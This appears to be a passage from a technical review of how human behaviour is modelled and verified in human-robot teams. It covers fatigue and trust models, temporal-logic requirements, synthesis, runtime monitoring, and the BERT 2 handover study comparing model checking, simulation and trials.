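Leaving out the causes of errors also hides ways to prevent them. Many errors have predictable causes in memory, knowledge, perception or physical coordination, as Bolton and colleagues note, and a designer can prevent some of them by changing the machine. The list of 11 runs shows that a worker might forget to press stop, but not that moving the button next to the screw would make them less likely to forget.

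### Operators who get tired as they work

If errors become more likely with fatigue, the robot's plan should account for this when dividing the work. *A Learning Based Optimal Human Robot Collaboration with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) plans a shared task using a few levels of fatigue instead of a continuous curve. The person's fatigue stays the same or rises by one level whenever they perform an action or repair the robot, and stays the same or falls by one level when they are idle. For example, if the chance of staying the same during an action is 80%, the person takes five actions on average to move up a level.

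The planner has to complete a task stated in temporal logic while minimising a cost function. The function adds a penalty when a tired person is busy, when a rested person is idle, and when trust is low or the robot loses it through a failure. Setting the penalty for a rested person being idle means deciding how hard people should work, so those people should probably have a say in it.

Learning the model took 812,872 cycles, which ran in 206 seconds, a speed possible only in simulation. With a real person and one cycle a minute, it would take about a year and a half of continuous work.

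*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) considers a similar choice without a robot, in which an AI system either classifies a case itself or passes it to a human expert. The simulated expert improves during a warm-up phase, then declines along an S-shaped curve as the workload builds up. The expert errs with probability 1 − w, where w is their current performance, so a drop in w from 0.95 to 0.70 raises the error rate from 5% to 30%. A system that passes on too many easy cases early may therefore get poor answers on the hard ones later.

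The same idea would suit a robot that shares inspection work with a person, but the model would need to include short-term recovery. Currently, only cases passed to the expert add to fatigue, and short breaks do not reduce it. This simplification is reasonable for studying how to divide cases, but not for planning a shift.

### What if the probabilities are wrong?

An obvious objection to all these models is that their numbers come from small samples or guesses. The hospital example implausibly has a young, healthy patient walk at 18 centimetres a second and collapse from exhaustion after 23 minutes, or about 250 metres. The 2023 version uses milder fatigue rates. A young, healthy person reaches about 2% fatigue on a walk of about half a minute, compared with about 14% at the older rate.

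The confidence interval for a simulated result covers only the error from simulating a limited number of runs, not the error from estimating people's behaviour from a small trial. Suppose a robot gives a patient four instructions, and the mission succeeds only if the patient obeys all four. In a trial with 20 patients who each receive one instruction, 16 obey. If the model uses 80% as the chance of obeying each instruction, the mission succeeds 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and a million simulated runs will estimate this figure to within a fraction of a percentage point. But with only 20 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of obeying is 56% to 94%, which puts the mission's chance of success between 10% and 79%.

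*Sensitivity analysis* changes the inputs to find out which ones affect the result most. With many inputs, trying every combination takes too long. In *Towards Better Trust in Human-Machine Teaming through Explainable Dependability*, Bersani, Camilli and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 combinations of the patient's obedience, age and health, the robot's speed and battery, and everyone's positions. They ran statistical model checking on these and trained classifiers to predict success or failure. Given one mission that fails and one that succeeds, the best classifier would rate the successful one as more likely to succeed about 87% of the time.

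For one mission with a predicted 99% chance of failure, Bersani and colleagues then calculated how much each factor contributed. A disobedient patient had by far the largest weight towards failure (0.56), while the patient's age and fatigue profile weighed slightly against failure (−0.19). This suggests that the hospital should spend its time measuring how often patients follow instructions rather than how fast they tire. However, the weights apply only to missions similar to this one, and a longer corridor could make fatigue the main problem. The weights are also calculated from the model, so they cannot include a factor that the modeller left out.

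*Interval probabilities* put the uncertainty into the model. The model uses a range of 56% to 94% for the probability that patients obey, instead of a single value of 80%, and the checker computes the lowest and highest chance of success. The probability may also vary within the interval during a mission, which covers patients who become less cooperative over time.

Intervals can also help a designer choose a plan that works despite poor data. If the robot repeats each instruction once when the patient ignores it, and the second response is independent of the first, the worst-case chance of success rises from 10% to 43%. If more data showed that 160 out of 200 patients obey, the interval for obedience would narrow to about 74–85%, and the original plan's chance of success would lie between about 30% and a little over 50%.

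Neither technique corrects a model whose structure is wrong. For example, four in five patients might obey every instruction while the fifth obeys none. The trial would still record 80% obedience, but the mission would succeed 80% of the time instead of 41%, and repeating the instructions would not help. The hospital would have to give the same patients several instructions to tell the two cases apart. Asking patients why they refused would also help.

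## Guarantees that constrain only the robot

A hospital can measure how often patients follow instructions, but the next patient may do something no earlier patient did. Some engineers therefore specify only what the robot must do, whatever the person does, and leave the person's reasons and habits out of the model.

A guarantee that holds whatever the person does is attractive because engineers control the robot's program but not the patient's behaviour. The proof also stays valid when the robot moves to another ward with different patients. In practice, though, such guarantees nearly always hold only while the person acts within certain limits, and choosing those limits is much of the work.

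### Assumptions and guarantees

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* proves that a system behaves correctly as long as its input meets a specification. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that much of a robot teammate's input comes from the person. The proof then has the form "if the person does A, the robot does B", and it does not guarantee B if the person fails to do A.

For the handover of the cup, let "release" be the step at which the robot opens its grip:

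G (pull → X held) → G (release → held)

If a person who pulls on the cup is always still holding it one step later, then the robot never releases the cup when the person isn't holding it. This assumes little about the person, who may still ignore the cup, take an hour to decide, or let go two steps after pulling.

This formula is an "if … then" statement, so it is true whenever its first half is false. If the person lets go too early once, the robot can drop every cup that day without violating the formula. The robot could even make the assumption false itself by jerking the cup out of the person's fingers. Engineers should therefore choose assumptions that the robot cannot make false, and state separately what the robot does once one has failed.

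Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues write in *RoboWorld* that modelling a robot's environment may be impossible, but that one can still capture assumptions about it. They offer a restricted form of English for stating these assumptions, and every sentence in it has an exact mathematical meaning.

### Deriving a controller from its requirements

A model checker needs a controller that someone has already written. *Synthesis* generates the controller from the requirements. One way to do this is to treat the job as a game in which the robot chooses its actions and the person may reply with any move the assumptions allow. For a safety requirement, the computer works backwards:

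1. It marks every state that breaks the requirement as lost.
2. It also marks a state as lost if, whatever the robot does there, the person has a move that leads to a lost state.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no more lost states.
4. If the starting state is not lost, the controller only ever picks actions from which the person cannot reach a lost state.

If the starting state is lost, no controller can meet the requirement. Requirements with "eventually" need a more elaborate version of the same search.

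In a simple model of a handover, the robot either keeps its grip or releases the cup at each step, while the person either holds the cup or doesn't. Without any assumption about the person, releasing is never safe, because the person may let go at that moment. The computer therefore produces a robot that grips the cup forever, which prevents a drop but never completes the handover. If the engineer adds the requirement G (pull → F release), so that a pull eventually leads to a release, no controller can both meet it and guarantee that the cup won't be dropped. This tells the engineer that the handover needs some assumption about the person. If a person who pulls is assumed to still hold the cup one step later, the computer finds a controller that releases the cup one step after a pull.

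Kress-Gazit and colleagues rank four approaches from most to least exhaustive: synthesis, verification at design time, monitoring at run time, and testing. Synthesis takes the most computation and needs the coarsest model. A synthesised controller might distinguish "held" from "not held" but be unable to detect a grip that is slowly slipping. Testing can be used in far more realistic situations but gives no formal guarantee, so the researchers recommend combining methods.

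### Monitoring the robot while it works

A *run-time monitor* is a program that checks a specification continuously while the robot operates. If it detects a violation, it can stop the robot or switch it to a safe mode. It doesn't need to predict what the person will do, because it observes what they are doing, within the limits of the robot's sensors.

A monitor's usefulness depends on the property it checks. Without a deadline, a monitor for "the handover eventually happens" can never report a failure, because the handover might still happen later. A monitor for G (release → held) raises the alarm only when the cup is already falling. To warn earlier, it has to watch for early signs of trouble or for a person who breaks the assumptions. If someone has twice pulled on the cup and let go at once, for example, the robot could put it on the table instead.

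Some early signs are useful in many tasks. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention driver-assistance systems that suggest a break when the driver stares or stops moving their eyes. Such a system needs no information about where the driver is going or why they are tired.

### Judging a robot by its choices

The robot only knows about the person through its sensors, and these can be wrong. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher therefore argue for verifying the choices a robot makes given its beliefs, and not the outcomes of those choices. For the cup, this means proving the property that held even when a faulty sensor made the robot drop it:

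G (release → Bel_r held)

The argument for accepting this limited guarantee is that a program can act only on the information it has, so no program could guarantee more by itself. We often judge people the same way. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has not made a bad decision, and retraining the nurse won't help. If the cup falls despite this proof, the engineer knows to check the sensor, the person or the model rather than the rule for releasing it.

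*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a tool called AJPF that runs such checks directly on programs in the BDI language GWENDOLEN. The checks are done in advance, so they don't slow the robot down. One property it can check is that the robot eventually believes it has reached its destination. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) uses a framework that works with many BDI languages, provided each has a Java-based interpreter.

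Showing that good choices lead to good outcomes requires a separate estimate of how often the robot's beliefs are false, which can be high even when each sensor reading is usually right. Suppose a sensor wrongly reports a grip in 1% of readings, the robot reads it ten times a second, and the person takes ten seconds to reach for the cup. If the errors are independent, a robot that always chooses correctly given its beliefs still has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of receiving at least one false report during the reach.

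### What people ask of a robot teammate

A team wants more from a robot than not dropping things. The taxonomy by Mavridou and colleagues is the broadest survey of requirements from standards bodies, engineers and researchers. They sorted 361 requirements from 14 of 72 candidate sources into six categories with 21 subcategories, then tested the scheme on 448 requirements from 19 other sources.

| Category | Example | First set | Second set |
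|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | The robot tells the operator when a safety-critical operation changes mode | 56 | 70 |
| Control and coordination | After a failure, the robot resumes only when someone outside its workspace restarts it | 59 | 62 |
| Communication and decision support | A decision aid tells the operator when a problem is beyond it | 100 | 131 |
| Safety and risk mitigation | The robot stops, or asks the operator to take over, when it exceeds a safety threshold | 61 | 60 |
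| Team performance monitoring | The robot monitors its human teammates' actions and performance | 9 | 21 |
| Team capabilities and authority | The automation helps most when the person's workload is highest | 76 | 104 |

Two researchers found a subcategory for 412 of the 448 new requirements (92%). The remaining 36 fitted one of the six categories but none of its subcategories. This is good evidence that the scheme covers the field, though requirements would easily fit headings as broad as "communication and decision support".

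The requirements mostly constrain the machine. The subcategory that covers limits on the person contains only 12 requirements in the first set and 17 in the second. Even its example, that users should get an adequate understanding of how the automation works, is a duty of whoever designs the system or trains the users. The first set contains 35 requirements about showing the robot's status to the person, but only five about telling the robot about the person. The five experts whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed noticed this imbalance. They also questioned whether the human should always control the robot, since a robot may have to guide someone who is making a mistake.

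Of the 448 requirements in the second set, only one concerns recovery from failure, and four concern overriding the robot or shutting it down. This gap is worrying for anyone whose proof relies on assumptions about people, because the proof no longer helps once a person breaks those assumptions.

Shared goals have no category, but Mavridou and colleagues excluded sources that dealt solely with shared goals or joint intentions in research on multi-agent systems, so the missing category doesn't show that nobody wants them. Trust has no category either. They considered an existing framework with headings such as "calibrated trust" and "common ground", but started from a NASA standard whose headings name concrete interactions. They say that requirements for sharing information support calibrated trust. Starting from concrete interactions is sensible for verification. A verifier can check that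 a robot displays its battery level without modelling the person, but would need such a model to check that the display leaves them with the right amount of trust.

### From a hazard to a formula

To make such requirements checkable for the robot that helps people put on a jacket, Chakraborty and colleagues turned 146 requirements in ordinary English into 117 different formal ones. They had to split some requirements, including one that required the robot to track the user's position, warn them at a boundary and/or provide an emergency stop, which became three. Others were duplicates. For instance, two separate hazards both led to the rule that the robot pauses and reminds the user to keep still if there is a risk of collision.

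FRET's structured English has a slot for each part of a requirement: when it applies, which component must act, how soon, with what probability, and what it must achieve. Here is one requirement at each stage, with shorter names:

- English: the robot shall perform corrective action "in a timely manner" when it is required.
- Structured English: upon *needed*, Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy *applied*.
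- Temporal logic: G ((¬needed ∧ X needed) → X F≤30 applied) ∧ (needed → F≤30 applied)

F≤30 means "now or within the next 30 steps", so the limit is 30 seconds only if each step lasts one second. The first half of the formula covers a need that arises during the run, and the second half covers one that exists at the start.

Because of the word "upon", the 30 seconds start when the need *arises*. If the robot applies a correction that doesn't work, the need continues but does not arise again, so this formula never requires a second attempt.

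The same expert supplied the 30 seconds and turned "a high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions into a probability of at least 0.9. In another requirement, "timely" became five steps. Chakraborty and colleagues spent about ten hours over ten weeks clarifying with this expert what the requirements meant. A probability of 0.9 seems low for a robot that touches people. If a robot meets the limit exactly and its errors are independent, it detects five possible collisions in a row only 59% of the time. Engineers cannot use FRET to check whether they have chosen such numbers well.

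#### Why "immediately" and "before" are so common

Of the 117 requirements, 44 use the timing "immediately" and 38 use "before", which together make up 70.1%. Only three explicitly use "eventually". In earlier case studies with FRET, the most common timings were "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint".

The "immediately" requirements mostly make the robot react to something that has just happened, such as losing sight of the user. The "before" requirements mostly stop the robot from moving on too early, for example by making it check a garment before confirming that it has found the right one. Both suit a robot with an unpredictable partner. The robot can't make the user hold their arm still, but it can stop when the arm moves and wait until the arm is back in place before continuing.

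One of the "before" requirements says that dressing counts as complete only after the robot has performed it correctly. Its formula is equivalent to

¬complete W (correct ∧ ¬complete)

Once the robot has dressed someone correctly, this formula is permanently satisfied. Unless the engineer treats each dressing as a new run, the robot could declare the task complete the next morning with the jacket still on its hanger.

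Some formulas also depend on what the robot detects. One requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while giving spoken feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, which requires the robot to stop when it detects speech, so a robot with its microphone switched off would satisfy it.

#### Requirements that no robot can meet

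FRET's realisability check found the conflict mentioned earlier, in which one rule requires immediate confirmation of a command and another requires several channels of communication first. A third rule, for loud background noise, conflicts with the first in the same way. Chakraborty and colleagues propose changing the first rule so that the robot must use several channels before it confirms when there is ambiguity or risk. They ran the check again but did not report the result, so we don't know whether the change resolved the conflict.

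The change also weakens the rule, which originally required the robot to confirm the command. The new version only restricts when the robot may confirm it, so a robot that never confirms anything would satisfy the rule.

In four of the six categories, other failures occurred at the first step of a run. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute these to missing assumptions about the initial state of the robot and its surroundings. The tool also ran out of time on several groups of requirements. It ignores probabilities in this kind of check, so even a clean result would not show that a robot can reach the 0.9.

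### Checking again while the sleeve goes on

A requirement about the chance of success may hold for one user and fail for another. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, let the dressing robot repeat the check as it learns about its user. Their model covers a single hazard, a garment that snags. The robot may ask the user to free it, try to free it itself, or abort the task. Among other things, they require that:

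- the chance of aborting stays below 10%
- the chance of completing the task exceeds 90%
- the chance of completing it on time exceeds 95%.

Running a model checker during dressing could take too long. Rafiq and colleagues therefore use one beforehand to produce an algebraic formula for the chance of reaching a given state, with the uncertain probabilities left as variables. During dressing, the robot updates its estimates of those probabilities and substitutes them into the formula, which takes very little computation. If the risk of an undetected snag getting worse exceeds 0.5, for example, the robot can switch to gentler movements or abort.

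The model represents the person by a single number, the probability that asking them for help fails. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 5%, weighted as if it came from ten observations, and the user then fails to free the sleeve in five of ten attempts. If all ten attempts count equally, the estimate rises to 27.5%, halfway between 5% and the observed 50%. The actual method gives recent attempts more weight, so the robot can detect when a user is getting tired.

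The method depends on having the right formula, and one published example shows how this can go wrong. For the chance that a snag gets worse undetected, Rafiq and colleagues give a formula that one can rewrite as

(99 − 98p₂ − 100p₂p₃) / (100 − 88p₂)

Here p₂ is the chance per step that the robot notices a possible snag, and p₃ is the chance that it then goes on monitoring for another step. They describe high values of p₃ as dangerous, but in the formula the risk falls as p₃ rises. If p₂ is 0.8, the formula gives a risk of 70% when p₃ is 0, 43% when p₃ is 0.1 and −66% when p₃ is 0.5. The formula matches their model only if the robot acts on a possible snag with probability 0.88, which leaves at most 0.12 for p₃. A robot that used the formula with a higher p₃ would get a meaningless result, so it should check p₃ first.

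Rafiq and colleagues report dressing trials of the robot's basic reactions to snags and discomfort, but they evaluated this planning layer only in theory. They don't say whether the 10% limit on aborted tasks holds. With the constants they publish for one calculation, the robot gives up without trying anything on 25% to 35% of the snags it sets out to fix, so the limit could be hard to meet.

### Who writes the rules?

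Experts in human behaviour usually can't write temporal logic. *RoboScene* (Hendry, Cavalcanti and McCall, 2025) addresses this with a notation for psychologists and human-factors engineers. It builds on sequence diagrams, in which each participant has a vertical line and arrows between the lines show who does what and in which order. New symbols distinguish people with different traits, so an assumption could apply to trained operators but not to visitors. Each diagram has a precise meaning in tock-CSP, a mathematical language for timed processes, so engineers can connect the diagrams to a model of the robot's software and check the two together. The paper demonstrates this on an industrial case.

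*Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions*, by Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, helps designers check a robot's side of a conversation against social norms. A norm such as not interrupting people constrains only the robot, even though it is meant to make the conversation go well for both sides.

A robot's plan can also come from a language model, whose behaviour is about as hard to specify as a person's. One can still check the plan, because it is a finite list of steps. *VeriPlan* (2025) combines a language model that plans for ordinary users with a rule translator, a "flexibility adjuster" and a model checker. It uses templates for constraints on the order and timing of steps. If a robot and a person are assembling a table, one such constraint might be

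¬let_go_of_top W legs_attached

A checker can reject any plan in which the robot lets go of the table top first, regardless of how the language model produced it. This division of labour is attractive, but the templates cover a finite set of scenarios, the user has to think of the rule, and the translation has to preserve its meaning. The evaluation of *VeriPlan* involved 12 people, enough to find design problems but too few to establish how often it prevents bad plans. The check also relies on the person attaching the legs when the plan says they will.

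### A safe robot in an unsuccessful team

The fewer assumptions a designer makes about people, the less the robot may be able to do. Suppose a robot arm handing someone a cup moves at half a metre per second, takes 0.4 seconds to stop, and must never be moving when it touches the person. If the person's hand can approach at two metres per second, the hand covers 80 centimetres and the arm travels another 10 before it stops. The arm therefore has to start braking when the hand is 90 centimetres away, which is further than most people can reach. The arm could get closer by moving very slowly, but the handover would take much longer. If the designer assumes that people reach for the cup at no more than half a metre per second, 30 centimetres is enough, but the guarantee no longer covers someone who grabs the cup faster than that.

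A robot can also help too much. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe rehabilitation robots that must keep patients upright but should otherwise stay out of the way, so that the patients exercise their own muscles. A robot that constantly supports its patient prevents falls but defeats the purpose of the therapy.

Even a useful robot can meet all its requirements while the team fails. Suppose the dressing robot's user has a tremor. Each time their arm moves towards it, the robot detects a possible collision, pauses and reminds them to keep still. After 20 minutes of this, the user is still not wearing the jacket, even though the robot has followed every rule about pausing and reminding.

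Rafiq and colleagues' requirement to complete dressing more than 90% of the time would expose the problem, but meeting it depends on the user as well as the robot. The same robot could meet it with one user and fail with another, so checking it requires a model of the user, whether as a set of probabilities or as an agent in a model of the whole team.

A designer who wants to avoid modelling the user can at least make the robot ask someone else for help:

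G (third_pause → F carer_called)

The robot can guarantee this whatever the user does. It cannot guarantee that the carer comes.

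## Whether a proof about the model holds for the real team

Every result so far is about a model in which the person is simpler than any real person. The five views on what should represent the person differ first on how much this simplification matters.

### When a result carries over

A proof that a property always holds in the model also covers the real team if everything the team can do matches some run of the model. The model can include extra runs, such as one where the person lets go of the cup 50 times in a row, which no real person would do. These only make the property harder to prove. But if the model leaves out something the real team can do, the team may violate the property despite the proof.

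A counterexample, by contrast, justifies a fix only if a real team could produce it, so a model full of unrealistic runs wastes engineers' time. Estimating a probability requires the most accurate model, because the model has to contain the right runs and give them roughly the right probabilities.

Tumova and colleagues report that some planners treat the person as an adversary, some as a collaborator and some as an agent with uncertain behaviour, while others leave the person out and use feedback instead. An adversary is the safest choice for a proof, since it can do whatever a real person can. The other choices rest on facts about people:

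| What stands for the person | What has to be true of real people | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with beliefs and goals | They do only what the model lists, under the conditions it lists | An astronaut starts building without telling the rover |
| A degree of trust | The trust variable predicts when new people will step in | Two people with the same estimated trust reliably act differently |
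| A mental picture of the robot | Their picture is one that the checker tried, and they act on it | A user expects something that no engineer thought of |
| Chance and error | The measured frequencies hold for the next group | One patient in five ignores every instruction |
| Almost nothing | They stay within the few limits that the proof assumes | A hand moves faster than the limit |

### One handover, checked three ways

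The BERT 2 study, which appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in 2020, put a verified model next to real people. In the full task, the robot picks up an object, carries it to the person and announces that it is ready. If its sensors do not confirm in time that the person is ready, it cancels the handover. Webster and colleagues applied three techniques to the same requirements:

- **Probabilistic model checking.** The model has about 300 lines of code in nine modules. Four describe the person, four describe the robot and its sensors, and one keeps time.
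- **Simulation-based testing.** The robot's real control code runs in a physics simulator with a simplified human head and hand. Run-time monitors check the requirements.
- **Trials.** Ten volunteers each took an object from the real robot ten times.

They compared the techniques mainly on the success rate, which had to reach 95% for a factory or 60% for a research laboratory.

The model checker calculated a 99.9995% probability of success, or about five failures in a million handovers. The modelled robot could reread its sensors until 100 seconds had passed, and nothing else in the model could go wrong.

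In the simulator, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The robot sometimes dropped the object while picking it up or carrying it, which the formal model could not represent. The first version of the monitor that judged success would also have missed these drops, because it started only after the sensors confirmed that the person was ready. Webster and colleagues rewrote it to start when the robot grasps the object.

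They then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times without a person. It dropped the object three times, so the problem was smaller than it had appeared in simulation. With the volunteers, 88 of 100 handovers succeeded. Of the 12 failures, seven happened because the pressure sensor did not detect the person's pull, three because the motion-tracking system lost the object, and two because the robot dropped it.

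The three techniques gave 100%, 80% and 88%, and only the formal model met the factory requirement. An engineer who relied on that model alone would have sent the factory a robot that fails about one handover in eight.

### How the three figures came to agree

Webster and colleagues then corrected the formal model in steps:

| Change to the formal model | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| First version, with guessed sensor errors | 99.9995% |
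| Sensor errors as observed in the trials | 99.9995% |
| Each sensor gives one reading per handover | 90.0% |
| The robot drops the object 2% of the time | 88.2% |
| The control program crashes 0.2% of the time | 88.0% |

Better sensor data alone changed almost nothing. The trials had measured how often a sensor failed per *handover*, while the model applied that rate to each *reading* and let the robot try again. This gives someone who pulls too gently many independent chances to be noticed, although a real person may well keep pulling gently on every try.

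They also gave the simulator more realistic weights, materials and joint limits, and made its motion tracking lose the object in 3.1% of readings. They lowered the weakest simulated pull by trial and error from 5 newtons to 1, at which point the pressure sensor missed about as many pulls as in the trials. In 500 new runs, 87.8% of the handovers succeeded.

Webster and colleagues conclude that BERT 2 meets the 60% requirement but not the 95% one, and that the agreement justifies more confidence than any single technique would. The conclusion is right, but the agreement adds little to it. The formal model's last figure is just a product:

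0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The first three factors are the shares of trials in which the pressure sensor, the tracking and the grip worked. The model reproduces the success rate of the trials because its numbers came from them. The three results also lie within 0.2 percentage points of one another, but 100 handovers can only place the true rate between about 80% and 94%. That range is enough to rule out both 95% and 60%. Webster and colleagues accept that the trials alone would have given a similar figure.

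If the techniques still disagree after several rounds, they suggest relying on the lowest result. Estimates of 92%, 98% and 93% would then support the claim "at least 92%". This is safe only if the techniques don't share an optimistic assumption, but here all three assume a trained and willing partner.

The comparison was more useful for finding mistakes. In one of the 500 simulated runs, the motion-planning software failed to respond in time and the robot's control program crashed. If this happens equally often on the real robot, there is an 82% chance that 100 trials would not reveal it. It may also never happen there, because the simulation puts a different load on the computer. After adding the crash to the formal model, Webster and colleagues could calculate its effect on other requirements.

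### What each technique covered

The remaining requirements show more clearly what each technique can and cannot test. The simulation and trial columns give how many runs passed, out of those in which the requirement could be judged.

| Requirement | Formal model | Simulation | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handover if the person is not ready | 100% | 53 of 53 | never arose |
| A handover if the person is ready | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
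| A decision within the time limit | 100% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| The robot times out, releases or refuses | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| The robot's hand does not close when the person is too close | not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| The robot starts at restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Hand speed under 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | not modelled | never arose | 90 of 90 |

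The formal model covers every run of a very coarse system. The final version has 15,623 states and no speeds or distances, so it cannot express the last three requirements. Adding speeds and distances might make the model too large to check. The simulator includes physical detail but samples only some runs, and each takes about 69 seconds, so 500 runs take nearly ten hours. The trials use the real robot and real people, but there were only 100 of them.

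Every volunteer was ready every time, so the trials with people never tested the first requirement in the table. This is worrying because that requirement protects people from a release they aren't ready for. The formal model gives 100% for it, but in that model the person never looks away or pulls wrongly, and the sensors never report a pull that isn't there. Webster and colleagues set this last error rate to zero because the trials had shown no such error, but the trials could not have shown one without an unready person.

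The volunteers were also unusually good partners. Eight of the ten had a background in robotics, and all of them practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, which took 4.8 attempts on average. Even so, their individual scores ranged from six to ten successes out of ten, and the volunteer who scored six was a postdoctoral roboticist. Webster and colleagues acknowledge these limits and claim a success rate only for this "typical use case".

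### Three ways for a proof to fail

If a verified team fails, the property may have been wrong, or the model of the robot, or the model of the person. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for an imagined assembly cell. If real runs differ from formal ones, engineers should revise the human model, the rules of the interaction or the limits they set on its timing. (Webster and colleagues add faults in the verification tools themselves, which are less likely with established tools.)

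BERT 2 provides an example of each:

- **A wrong property.** The simulator's perfect score for handing over to a ready person contradicts the trials. Its monitor counted people as ready only when the *sensors* reported that they were, so it could never detect a failure caused by a sensor. This is the confusion from the cup example, between what is true and what the robot believes.
- **A wrong robot model.** The formal model's robot never dropped anything and its program never crashed.
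- **A wrong human model.** The simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, while real people did so in at least 90 of the 100 trials.

The techniques differ in which of these mistakes they can reveal:

| | Wrong property | Wrong robot model | Wrong human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | If it is too strict: an engineer sees that the run is acceptable | If the robot does something it cannot do | If the person does something nobody would do |
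| Simulation | If someone watches the runs and disagrees with the monitor | If the simulator includes the missing detail | Rarely, because the simulated person is also a model |
| Trial | If observers judge the outcome independently | If the fault is common enough to appear | If the volunteers resemble the eventual users |

A counterexample can only expose behaviour that is in the model. If the property is too weak, or the model omits something people do, the checker reports success and there is no counterexample to examine.

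It can be hard to tell whether the model of the person or the model of the robot is wrong. In all seven cases where the pressure sensor missed a pull, the volunteer had pulled more gently than usual. In the simulator, Webster and colleagues attributed the misses to the person and lowered the force of the simulated pull. In the formal model, they attributed them to the robot and raised the sensor's error rate. Both changes reproduce the observed 7%, but asking people to pull firmly should help only if the first explanation is right.

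The formal model of the person has another flaw, which the trials could not reveal. Webster and colleagues included states for a person who is tired, bored or off task, and the modelled robot ends the handover when the person enters one of them. The modelled robot reads these states directly, although BERT 2 senses only gaze, pressure and position. This makes no difference while the chance of losing interest is zero, but anyone who raised that chance to study distracted people would be testing a robot that detects boredom perfectly.

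### Other comparisons with people

Even in recent work, verified models are rarely compared with observed people. In their 2026 overview of related research, Chakraborty and colleagues still cite the handover study as the example that combines model checking, simulation and experiments. The assembly cell in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering* illustrates a procedure and is not a trial. Under this procedure, engineers are supposed to revise the models until they stop changing, but that can also happen because the models fit one group of workers very closely.

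Lestingi (2021), in *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human Robot Interactions*, made a partial comparison for the Milan group's hospital robot by replacing the modelled patients' random choices with those of a real user, who steered human figures in a simulator. The formal model predicted a 90–100% chance of finishing on time in each of three set-ups. In roughly 100 simulated missions per set-up, the observed rates were 96.1%, 94.5% and 100%.

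The average error was 0.13% for the robot's battery and 5.35% for human fatigue. The simulator calculated the fatigue from a formula, and nobody measured it in real people. The group's later trials with a real robot also used virtual people.

Two failures that Lestingi deliberately caused are more informative. In one, the second person set off about 270 seconds late and the robot's battery ran out. Starting with a fuller battery solves this without changing the model. In the other, someone in poor health left the planned route and walked until exhausted. The modelled patients could disobey, stop or start, but they could not leave the route, so the estimated chance of success did not account for this possibility, and only someone able to rewrite the model can correct that.

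*Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues) shows that the verification result also depends on the probability the designer assigns to each kind of human error. A designer who has not measured those errors could therefore get a good result by modelling the person as careful.

### Predicting what new teams will do

A better test would fix the model first and then compare its predictions with results from people whose data were not used to build it. The BERT 2 results allow a small version of this test after the fact. The first five volunteers in the published table succeeded in 43 of 50 handovers, so a model fitted to them would have predicted an 86% success rate for the other five. Those five succeeded in 45 of 50, or 90%, and chance easily explains the difference. But this test is easy to pass because both groups had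 the same training and did the same task.

Predicting the effect of a change would be harder. If the robot asked new volunteers to pull firmly, the simulator implies that the sensor would miss almost no pulls, while the formal model implies that it would still miss about 7%. If the formal model is right, the chance of seeing no missed pull in 100 handovers is less than one in 1,000, so even a small trial could distinguish between them.

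The new teams should also include untrained people and some who deliberately look away or let go, using an object that can be dropped safely. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people become less cautious as they get used to a machine, so further trials some weeks later would show whether the model still fits. A robot that updates its probabilities while it works, as the dressing robot of Rafiq and colleagues does, can correct an outdated probability but cannot add a behaviour that its model lacks.

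Such trials need more people than the existing studies had. Measuring a success rate of about 88% to within three percentage points takes around 450 handovers, and more if each volunteer contributes many of them. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot releases an object too early less than once in 1,000 handovers would take about 3,000 handovers with no early release.

For failures that rare, a proof is more practical, and researchers can use their trials to test its assumptions about people. The proof for the cup assumed that a person who pulls is still holding on one step later. A robot can record whether this is true at every handover in ordinary use, so testing the assumption doesn't require any dropped cups.

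## Human behaviour that resists formal treatment

Much of teamwork is hard to formalise because people don't agree on what terms like trust mean. An engineer who wants to prove that a nurse will trust the robot, or that the robot won't embarrass a patient, first has to decide what would make either statement true. It is easier to record whether a person who pulls on a cup is still holding it a moment later, because everyone agrees on what holding a cup means. The five views of the person also differ on whether anyone can define trust or embarrassment precisely enough for a proof.

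Some behaviour is hard to model for lack of measurements, and some for deeper reasons:

- **Short of data.** The behaviour has a clear definition, but researchers have not measured it well enough. An example is how often a worker glances at a robot that has made no mistakes for six months.
- **Approximate.** The modeller has to replace the behaviour with something simpler. A robot can record that someone looked where it pointed, but not that they understood why it was pointing.
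- **No agreed definition.** Researchers use the same word for different things, so two correct proofs about "trust" may be about different properties.

### Do the measures of trust agree?

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, observing their behaviour, or recording physiological signals. If all three methods measured the same thing, their results would rise and fall together, and a modeller could use the most convenient one.

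Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, but there is no standard set of questions. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, report that trust concepts and questionnaires have proliferated, and that some are much better validated than others. According to the review *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% of the papers it covered used questions written for their particular application, and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure.

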